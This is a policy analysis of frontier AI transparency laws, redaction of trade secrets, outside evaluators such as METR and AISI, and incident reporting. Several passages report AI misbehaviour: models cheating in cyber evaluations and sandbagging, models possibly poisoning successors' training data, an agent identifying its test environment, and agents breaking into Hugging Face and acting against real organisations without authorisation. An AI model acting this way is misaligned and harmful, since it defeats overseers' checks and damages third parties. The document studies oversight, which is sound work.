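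### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and also requires safety frameworks and transparency reports. Like California, New York will receive confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues note. Before New York finalised its bill, the trade association CCIA compared it with California's and found that both let developers redact trade secrets and security details.

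The New York bill had one check that California's lacked. Hattingh, who examined the bill in September 2025, reported that the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security could ask to see the unredacted framework. That might discourage a company from hiding too much, but he pointed out that neither office had to ask, and that the bill didn't specify what they could do with the information.

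The European Union relies more on the regulator. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models of any size, but presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risks have additional legal duties. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice and supplying the AI Office with a framework that meets its criteria. Unlike SB 53, the Code also specifically requires a developer's report on each model to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

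A regulator can read sensitive passages and ask the company about them without revealing them to the company's competitors. But if the regulator is understaffed or too trusting, journalists and independent researchers can't make up for it, because they haven't seen the document. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, with redacted summaries for the public and full reports for state officials, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

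### Legal status and federal pre-emption

As of late November 2026, SB 53 was in force, the RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027, and Congress had not passed any of the proposed federal equivalents, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Leading companies signed a voluntary pact at the White House in September, but it creates no legal requirement, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

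The main threat to the state laws is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing either (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House followed with a policy framework calling for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard to replace state rules. Two earlier attempts at pre-emption had failed in Congress (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026).

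KPMG (2026) warned in August that some state AI laws might still face a legal challenge or pre-emption. Congress looks unlikely to act soon. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcaster Wiblin says that pre-emption requires an act of Congress and that, from what he hears in Washington, it is "basically off the table" for the current session. His account is second-hand, but it fits with the earlier failures.

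SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with the federal government. A federal agency could perhaps use such a contract to keep information about a model secret, overriding California's disclosure rules without a new law from Congress.

### The trade-secrets argument

Hattingh was worried about the redaction rules in SB 53 before the bill became law. He thinks the trade secret exemption is broad enough to cover information the public needs to judge catastrophic risks.

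Information generally counts as a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and it is commercially valuable because competitors don't have it. Model weights qualify, and so might the amount of computing a company used, its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) or its knowledge of which research ideas failed. Even the fact that it has achieved a particular capability could be a trade secret. Companies in other industries have claimed this protection for fracking chemicals, cigarette ingredients and the diversity of their workforce.

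Some of these claims would be valid and still leave the public badly informed. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which competitors could copy if they knew its basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers could not then judge whether the test was any good.

A company could also make weak trade secret claims to hide something embarrassing. Establishing whether information is a trade secret often takes a court case, and until then the company's claim stands. Hattingh objects that the bills had no process for testing these claims. SB 53 became law without such a process.

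#### Two remedies

Hattingh's first proposal is a public-interest test. A company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that the public needs to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. It could still redact that information for security reasons, and the law could exempt some things, such as model weights, from publication. The company in Hattingh's example would have to look for a way to explain its safety test without revealing the premise, and publish the premise if it found none.

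He also proposes that developers send their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general. If the attorney general objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish the revised document. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims and let the public petition it to do so.

Hattingh considers the public-interest test more important, partly because it gets harder to introduce over time. US law treats trade secrets as property, and the Constitution's Takings Clause restricts the government's power to take private property without compensation. A company's case is stronger if it invested while reasonably expecting its secrets to stay secret.

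In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the US Environmental Protection Agency publish data about Monsanto's pesticides. The Court struck the law down for data the company had supplied under a promise of secrecy, but upheld it for data supplied after the law had passed. This suggests that California could add a public-interest test for future documents. However, in 2002 a federal appeals court protected Philip Morris's cigarette ingredients from disclosure, even though nobody had promised the company secrecy, because governments had traditionally let tobacco companies keep them secret. The longer AI developers redact trade secrets without challenge, the easier it may be for them to make a similar argument.

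#### The industry's side

Developers and their allies tend to make a more general case against strict rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and heavily burden companies. OpenAI is friendlier to disclosure in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, saying that it creates accountability and supports independent scrutiny, but doesn't want rules to put unnecessary barriers in the way of start-ups and researchers.

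The point about vulnerabilities is a weak objection to Hattingh's proposals, since companies could still redact anything that would help an attacker. The commercial objection is stronger. A company that expects to have to publish the premise of its best safety test has less reason to invest in a better one, and a competitor could use the published method for free.

This is a reason to apply the public-interest test sparingly, but it isn't an objection to the review procedure, because an official who reads a redacted passage in confidence reveals nothing to a competitor. The main difficulty is finding officials who know enough about AI to judge whether a passage contains a valuable secret or would merely embarrass the company.

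### How specific a framework has to be

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore publish a vague framework that omits details it would otherwise redact, and probably still comply.

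*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53 led by Scott Singer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years to come. Singer and his co-authors defend the law's general approach, arguing that AI changes so fast that strict rules might soon be out of date, but that waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore leaves companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies are meant to verify their claims.

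The law relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries but has no power to inspect the models or the records behind them. Singer and his co-authors accept that California will need more capacity for evaluation. One of the report's authors has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser on the report now works at OpenAI. All three organisations have a stake in how companies' claims are verified.

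#### What the scores measure

Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how much frameworks commit companies to. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it oversees the process, with the four areas weighted equally. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one where it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on oversight and another scored the rest, and two more then checked the scores for consistency.

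Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low partly because the researchers compared a young industry with much older ones. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by imitating their competitors.

xAI shared the top score for transparency but got only 16% overall. A framework can promise plenty of openness and still contain few firm safety commitments. The promise may not mean much either, since xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card even though its framework committed it to sharing test results.

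The researchers scored only what companies had written in their frameworks, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one that wrote more. They also had to make many subjective judgments, though they published their reasons for each score. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their models, rather than what they promise in their frameworks. Both sets of scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline but can't yet show whether the law is working.

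#### Why companies write vaguely

SaferAI scored all 12 companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, a finding that bears directly on how SB 53 will work. Scores were often low because companies used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Most also used phrases such as "as appropriate" when describing major decisions, including whether to pause development.

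SB 53 fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if a model passes a particular cyberattack test, and another promises to "consider appropriate measures". If both models pass the test and both companies keep training, the attorney general has a strong case against the first company and almost none against the second.

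SB 53 does better on changes to frameworks. The researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. The law now requires companies to publish a justification for each material change, though they can still weaken their frameworks.

Minimum standards would address the incentive to be vague more directly. ARI (2026) proposes a federal law that would hold every published framework to minimum standards of adequacy. On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released similar recommendations from a panel of experts. The panel recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state legislature could consider the recommendations from 7 December, when it reconvened.

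### Disclosure about models in internal use

Developers increasingly use their best models to write training code, generate training data and test other models. Charnock and colleagues warn that a compromised model, or one with goals its developers did not intend, could manipulate safety research or poison its successor's training data months before the developer released anything. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose, or what it should make public.

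Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap. They are interested in any model that does "privileged tasks", which shape the company's research, development or core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. They work through the risks of disclosing each kind of information and propose ways to reduce them:

| Information about internal models | Main risk of disclosure | Proposed handling |
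|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores in coding and AI research | Little, but the tests are costly to run | Report after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner |
| Relation to the company's public models | Rivals learn of a new model long before its release | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
| Share of computing power | Reveals strategy and may speed up rivals | Publish a rough summary; give exact figures in confidence |
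| Tasks and degree of autonomy | Reveals how the company works; may cause bad publicity | Publish a broad list of uses; give details of autonomy to trusted third parties |
| Safeguards and attempts to defeat them | Helps attackers, or a model trying to avoid detection | Publish a general or redacted description; give details to trusted third parties |
| Rules for staff and who has access | May reveal weak management | Publish a summary; give sensitive details to regulators or third parties |

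If companies won't disclose all this, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items they think carry little risk. The company would describe its safeguards, the worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond. It would also say broadly how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones. It would report what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how those reviews work.

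The last item is especially useful because outsiders can track the number over time. If the share of changes that experts review fell from 90% to 20% within a year, people would know that the company was handing over control of its training process, even if they knew nothing else about how it worked.

Companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic said that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported being about four times as productive on average, and that the company tested the model for 24 hours for signs of unintended goals before allowing wide internal use. OpenAI said that its researchers used its coding model Codex to monitor and debug the training of new versions. But the companies chose which facts to disclose, and may have chosen ones that made them look good.

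#### Whether tiers of access solve the problem

Charnock and colleagues claim that developers can manage most of the risks of disclosure by publishing summaries and sharing the details in confidence. This is convincing for safeguards and proprietary methods. A regulator can learn how a monitoring system works without exposing those details to attackers, provided the regulator protects the information.

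But the confidential tier works only if regulators receive enough information. In California, they get a summary of the company's own risk assessment, and SB 53 does not require that summary to include the share of computing power, the degree of autonomy or the results of attempts to defeat the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues hope regulators will use their table to decide what to ask for, but until the risks are clearer, they leave it to companies to decide what to publish and what to share privately.

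A company could also understate the risks, and a reader without access to its models would struggle to notice. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their statements form a written record that regulators can use against them later. That seems too optimistic, because regulators can use the record only if someone discovers the truth, and the fines are small. Letting outsiders examine the models would be better, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

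How often companies report also matters. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, Anthropic proposed to California in October 2026 that companies issue risk reports at least every six months. These reports would also cover internal models substantially more capable than the public ones. Anthropic's proposal would give the public some information about powerful models that companies haven't released. But it could miss an important change in how a company uses a model it has already released, such as having the model train its successor with much less supervision.

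#### Whether disclosure speeds up rivals

The share of computing power that goes to internal models is the hardest information to handle, because competitors that see it rise may hurry to automate their own research. The rough summaries that Charnock and colleagues propose may not help much. For example, a company might report only whether internal models use less than a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half of its computing power for running models. If it moved from the lowest band to the highest within six months, competitors would still learn what they most wanted to know. Delaying the report would make the figure less useful to them, but would also leave the public with old information about something that changes quickly.

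Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think the overall risk of encouraging a race is minimal. They don't measure it, but they are probably right that publishing one more figure would make little difference when companies already advertise how much their models speed up research. Secrecy can encourage a race too, because a company that doesn't know what its competitors are doing may assume the worst. Figures showing that nobody was moving much computing power into automated research might reassure everyone.

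Governments may soon need the exact figures anyway. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Newsom's panel recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The panel also wants California to be able to limit the use of AI to design AI. To enforce a limit on computing power, the state would need exact figures rather than rough summaries, but it could collect them in confidence and publish only the industry total. SB 53 already requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish safety incidents in this anonymous, combined form. There are so few frontier developers that each could subtract its own figure from the total and make a decent guess about the others, so the state might have to publish the total late or round it heavily.

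## Confidential access for outside evaluators and auditors

A company can let an outsider check information that it keeps from the public. The outsider signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the model or the company's records, and publishes conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. Investors rely on a similar arrangement when they trust a company's audited accounts without seeing its invoices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual justification. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows evaluators the sensitive parts and has them publish their conclusions.

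Readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company. That is an improvement only if the evaluator saw enough to judge and was free to publish findings the company disliked.

### What each level of access can establish

| Access | What it can establish | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the public model | That a harmful behaviour exists | Little about the company, but it may log the evaluator's test questions |
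| The model before release, or with fewer safeguards | What the model can do if the safeguards fail | The existence of an unreleased model; dangerous answers |
| Unreleased safeguards | Whether they withstand skilled attackers | Ways to defeat them |
| Weights and inner workings | Whether the model hides abilities or recognises tests | The model itself, if a copy leaves |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the company's claims match its own evidence | Trade secrets and plans |
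| Conversations with staff | Whether people follow the written rules | Anything an employee knows, relevant or not |

Testing a model from outside can prove that it is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a tester who finds nothing may have stopped too early. The AI Security Institute found that AI agents appeared more capable when it let them use more computing power, and that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

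Evaluators with access to the weights can retrain the model slightly to see whether a missing ability suddenly appears, or examine its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. They don't have to take a copy, since they can run their programs on the company's computers.

An evaluator could not learn how a company behaves from its model alone, even with unlimited access to it. Suppose a developer claims that human experts review 90% of the changes to its training code. An evaluator with internal documents can read the policy and the company's own count. An evaluator with access to the logs can pick 200 changes at random and check how many were reviewed. It would probably have to ask the reviewers to find out whether they read the code or just clicked "approve".

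### Keeping secrets on the premises

The simplest protection is a secure room. Evaluators leave their phones outside and work on the company's machines, which have no internet connection. Security staff check any notes before the evaluators take them out of the building. This protects documents well, but it lets the company censor the notes and see which files the evaluators opened, which may reveal suspicions they want to keep from the company.

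Confidential computing can protect both sides' secrets. It uses a processor that encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. A test might go like this:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test and on what results it may release.
2. The company supplies the weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its test questions.
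3. The processor produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded. Each side checks the statement before handing over its decryption key.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The company never sees the questions, so it can't train its model to pass them, and the evaluator never sees the weights. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer, though, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around this kind of hardware protection. The signed statement also doesn't prove that the weights belong to the model the company uses, so the evaluator would need some way to check, such as comparing them with a digital fingerprint of the deployed model.

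Limiting the size of the results protects some secrets much better than others. A list of 1,000 passes and fails takes up 125 bytes, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, so nobody could smuggle the model out in the test results. But a valuable trade secret may fit in one sentence, such as the fact that a particular training method works.

Evaluators also remember what they read, which worries companies most when the evaluators work in their offices. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI feared that such evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

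Both measures would have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to admit that a safety check is a formality if a colleague is listening. An evaluator who can work at only one company cannot directly compare it with others, which matters when there are so few experienced evaluators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published reports on the risk that a model would sabotage its work, for example by tampering with safety research. It gave METR the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR (2026) reviewed the version dated 11 February and agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. It published its review on 12 March.

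The published review also discusses what Anthropic removed from the public version. SB 53 gives outsiders no right to read unredacted documents, and this discussion partly makes up for that because readers can at least learn whether someone who has seen the removed passages thinks the company had good reason to remove them.

METR did a similar review of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of letting AI automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the confidential evidence from its first review: five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to point out where its conclusions relied on information readers couldn't see.

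These reviews mainly test the company's own argument. Anthropic decided what evidence to present, and METR looked for weaknesses in it. An independent investigation would start from METR's own account of what could go wrong and look for evidence on each point, including any Anthropic had not thought to mention. METR's David Rein came closer to this when he attacked Anthropic's monitoring system.

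Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. If so, a review might improve a company's practices even when the reviewers find nothing wrong.

### Government testing of unreleased safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers at the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden requests and answers. Charnock and colleagues report that the testers found vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, and that the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. In September 2025 the Institute described its work with the two companies as voluntary and ongoing. By July 2026 it was also running test attacks on the monitors that companies use to watch their internal models.

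Testers send the company the details and publish a more general account. This works for safeguards because the company has a strong incentive to fix weaknesses outsiders find. It may be less willing to act on a finding that would delay a profitable release.

Government testers can also publish quickly. AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, released its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. Publishing that time is useful even if the method stays confidential, because readers can compare it with the time needed for the next model.

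### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such evaluators in September 2026 in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the essay proposes that third-party evaluators have permanent access to verify safety measures, that the leading companies coordinate on common safety standards, and that democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with one another.

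A company can act on the first part without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". The Council on Foreign Relations interpreted both companies as promising employee-level access, with only limited redactions of sensitive or legally privileged information.

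Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports, but said it normally redacted confidential information.

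On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

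METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also working with Anthropic, which was in early discussions with Hugging Face. When METR's staff started at Anthropic, UA.News still described a similar arrangement at OpenAI as a promise.

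METR's right to challenge redactions in public improves on earlier contracts. If METR writes that Anthropic unjustifiably removed a paragraph about an incident, readers will know what to ask about. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, and customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

Excluding architecture could become a problem. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which makes them easier to monitor. If Anthropic switched to a design whose reasoning people couldn't read, METR would need to know.

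#### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes the access but thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because banks have teams of examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents.

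Krell is right that the six can't read everything, but they might not have to. Suppose each reads 20 randomly chosen records of AI agents' work a day for 20 days, or 2,400 in total. If one record in 1,000 shows a serious problem, they have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one such record. If one in 10,000 does, the chance falls to about 21%. A small team can therefore find common problems but will probably miss rare ones, and a single rare failure by an AI agent can cause most of the damage.

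The calculation also assumes that the evaluators choose the sample themselves from complete records. If the company chooses the sample, reading more records helps much less.

### Who chooses the auditor and whether anyone must listen

Amodei had asked for stronger outside checks in June, arguing that Mythos had proved AI models were tools of national strategic consequence. The Decoder reported that he called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. METR has no comparable power over Anthropic, which can release a model even if METR publishes a warning about it.

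The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary pact that leading AI companies signed in September, commits them to working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for it. The document is one page long and does not specify how the reviews should work, as Reuters noted. A company could therefore claim to comply by hiring an inexperienced firm and showing it very little. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though President Trump has called it "morally binding".

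Illinois's law, SB 315, is more specific about who receives the findings. State officials will get the full audit reports, while the public will get only redacted summaries. Officials will be able to compare the two, which should discourage companies from using redactions to hide serious findings. They could also question a company about a bad report.

A register of auditors addresses a different problem, since anyone can claim to be an auditor. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people be able to report their misconduct. This would make it harder for a dishonest auditor to keep finding work. However, if companies can choose any registered auditor, they may still choose the one who will scrutinise them least.

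Audits also need a common measure of how thorough they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers can use these levels to judge how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels don't settle who should choose the auditor. A company could also buy a low-level audit and advertise it as proof of safety, but a law or an accord could prevent this by specifying the level it requires.

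The Council on Foreign Relations points out that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them, and have also hired away those organisations' staff with better pay and equity. It wants companies to disclose the funding and terms of their reviews, and to finance a separate non-profit that would pay evaluators. It also wants Congress to authorise an industry body to certify evaluators and enforce standards.

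A separate fund would remove the direct payment, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to return next year would still have a reason to be lenient. It would be better for a regulator or an independent body to assign the auditor and for the company to pay a fixed fee, whatever the auditor finds. The auditor would also need a legal right of access, because otherwise the company could turn away an auditor it disliked.

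### How confidential review can fail

#### Agreements that keep findings secret

Evaluators usually sign non-disclosure agreements before they get access. A contract seen by Reuters could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its report without the company's consent. Such terms are common in the technology industry, but a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, if a developer found that a cheaper training method made its models harder to control, it would have a commercial reason to hide what the public most needed to know.

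In September evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic announced its new arrangement, METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and that assessments appear promptly and disclose any limits on access. NDTV quotes METR's promise to describe such limits in its report on Anthropic.

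Describing the limits on an evaluator's access takes little effort and reveals almost no confidential information. Readers can use a sentence such as "we asked for the training logs and did not receive them" to judge how much weight to put on a reassuring conclusion, and it doesn't help attackers. OpenAI says evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions, but this disclosure is less useful if they can't also say what the redactions concerned.

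#### Dependence on the company

The company can punish an evaluator without breaking any contract by giving somebody else access to the next model. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

There is some direct evidence of this. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected what they chose to write and redact. They deserve credit for admitting this. Other evaluators may make the same compromises without telling anyone, or even without noticing.

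Funding can reduce this dependence. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a client, but it still can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

#### Too few qualified people

An evaluator needs to understand how frontier models work and how tests of them can fail. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Most people with this technical knowledge work for AI companies, often with equity as part of their pay, and few others have had internal access to a frontier model.

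Governments have extra difficulties. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how rigid promotion rules frustrate specialists in Britain. Security clearance is also slow and restrictive, so experts who haven't lived in the country for long may be unable to share what they know in classified settings.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that competing companies test one another's models before release. They have the expertise, but this would give each company's secrets to the people best able to profit from them. Competitors might also agree to test one another leniently. Amodei's call for coordination raises a related worry because it included a request for a narrow exemption from antitrust law. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests because the leading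 companies could use them to protect their position.

#### Evaluators as targets

An evaluator that works with several developers may hold confidential information from each of them and have a much smaller security budget than any of them. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Neither incident is evidence that a foreign intelligence service was involved, but intelligence services would have good reason to attempt similar attacks.

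Testers also have to protect themselves and others from the models. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent it had confined to a test environment had identified AISI by name, despite measures to stop it learning about its surroundings. The agent also inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. Later, during a routine cyber evaluation, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

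Embedding METR's staff at Anthropic helps prevent ordinary theft, because they can read Anthropic's documents on Anthropic's hardware and need not keep copies. But it also puts six more people inside the company, and spies could try to recruit them as easily as they could Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can apply the same background checks and monitoring to them as to its employees, provided it doesn't use the monitoring to find out which staff have been talking to METR.

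### What AISI and CAISSI can do

Government institutes avoid the problem of payment because taxpayers fund them. AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISSI's, and The New York Times puts AISI's government backing at £360 million (about $480 million), presumably over several years. In six months, METR alone raised commitments worth about seven times CAISSI's annual budget.

CAISI's main advantage is that it is part of the US government, which has authority over the leading Western developers, and can work with US security agencies. AISI depends more on goodwill. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The following month, according to The Indian Express' *UK given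 access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, a British minister announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all.

Neither institute has legal powers over developers, so both try to influence what companies do voluntarily. On 16 October, CAISSI and two US security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices are based partly on CAISSI's experience of running secure tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include using independent external auditors, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but companies don't have to follow the practices.

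Four days earlier, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its own statement, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which argues that AI has outpaced several of the methods used to manage its risks, and that risks now arise during development. Safety tests used to focus on whether a model was fit for public release. But according to the summary of the argument in Sina Finance's *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), a model with strong hacking skills can do harm while a company is still training it, evaluating it or using it internally. AISI wants to work with companies on better practices, which could later inform formal technical standards, but says it is not seeking to make them mandatory.

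If AISI is right about the timing, testers who receive a finished model shortly before its release are too late for some of the most important risks. They would need access during training, which is much more intrusive and companies have less reason to grant. Embedding evaluators in companies could provide this access, but so far that has happened only where a company has invited them.

Members of the UK Parliament think voluntary access is not enough. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's system, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, or that anyone will act if AISI and the company disagree about whether it is safe. A legal power would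 help with the first problem, but most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a developer might then release its model there late or not at all. The condition also would not cover models used only inside the company.

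## Reporting incidents: who is told, and when

In 2026, AI models at several companies got into other organisations' systems, often during training or testing. Usually only the developer had records showing what its models had done, so everyone else depended on the developer to notice and tell them.

### From detection to shared lessons

A company first has to detect an incident and contain it, for example by stopping the model and cutting off its network access. It should then tell the victims, who may need to change passwords and check for damage. It should also tell any authorities that can investigate or warn others, which may include foreign governments if the incident crosses borders. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for such reports. Later the company publishes an account so that other developers can look for the same problem in their own systems.

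Publishing early can expose a weakness that nobody has fixed. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it mentioned a previously unknown flaw in another company's software but didn't name the product until a week later. Attackers who read the first announcement knew roughly what kind of software to examine, but not which company made it.

If the company waits to tell victims, they can't replace stolen passwords or warn their own customers. OpenAI's models had also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it would notify the owners of affected services directly.

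Coordinated disclosure eases this conflict by withholding technical details until the flaw is fixed. Victims need to know immediately which accounts or systems the model reached, and when, but they can often protect themselves without knowing exactly how it got in. Withholding those details doesn't justify hiding the incident itself, because knowing that it happened rarely helps an attacker much.

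Companies can also share lessons privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an arrangement for exchanging information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But in November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) said that details of how the arrangement is used were unclear.

### The 2026 record

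| Case | Occurred | Discovery, notice and publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered its role and told Hugging Face on 20 July, then told the public on 21 July | 7 days from the end of the attack to OpenAI's notice |
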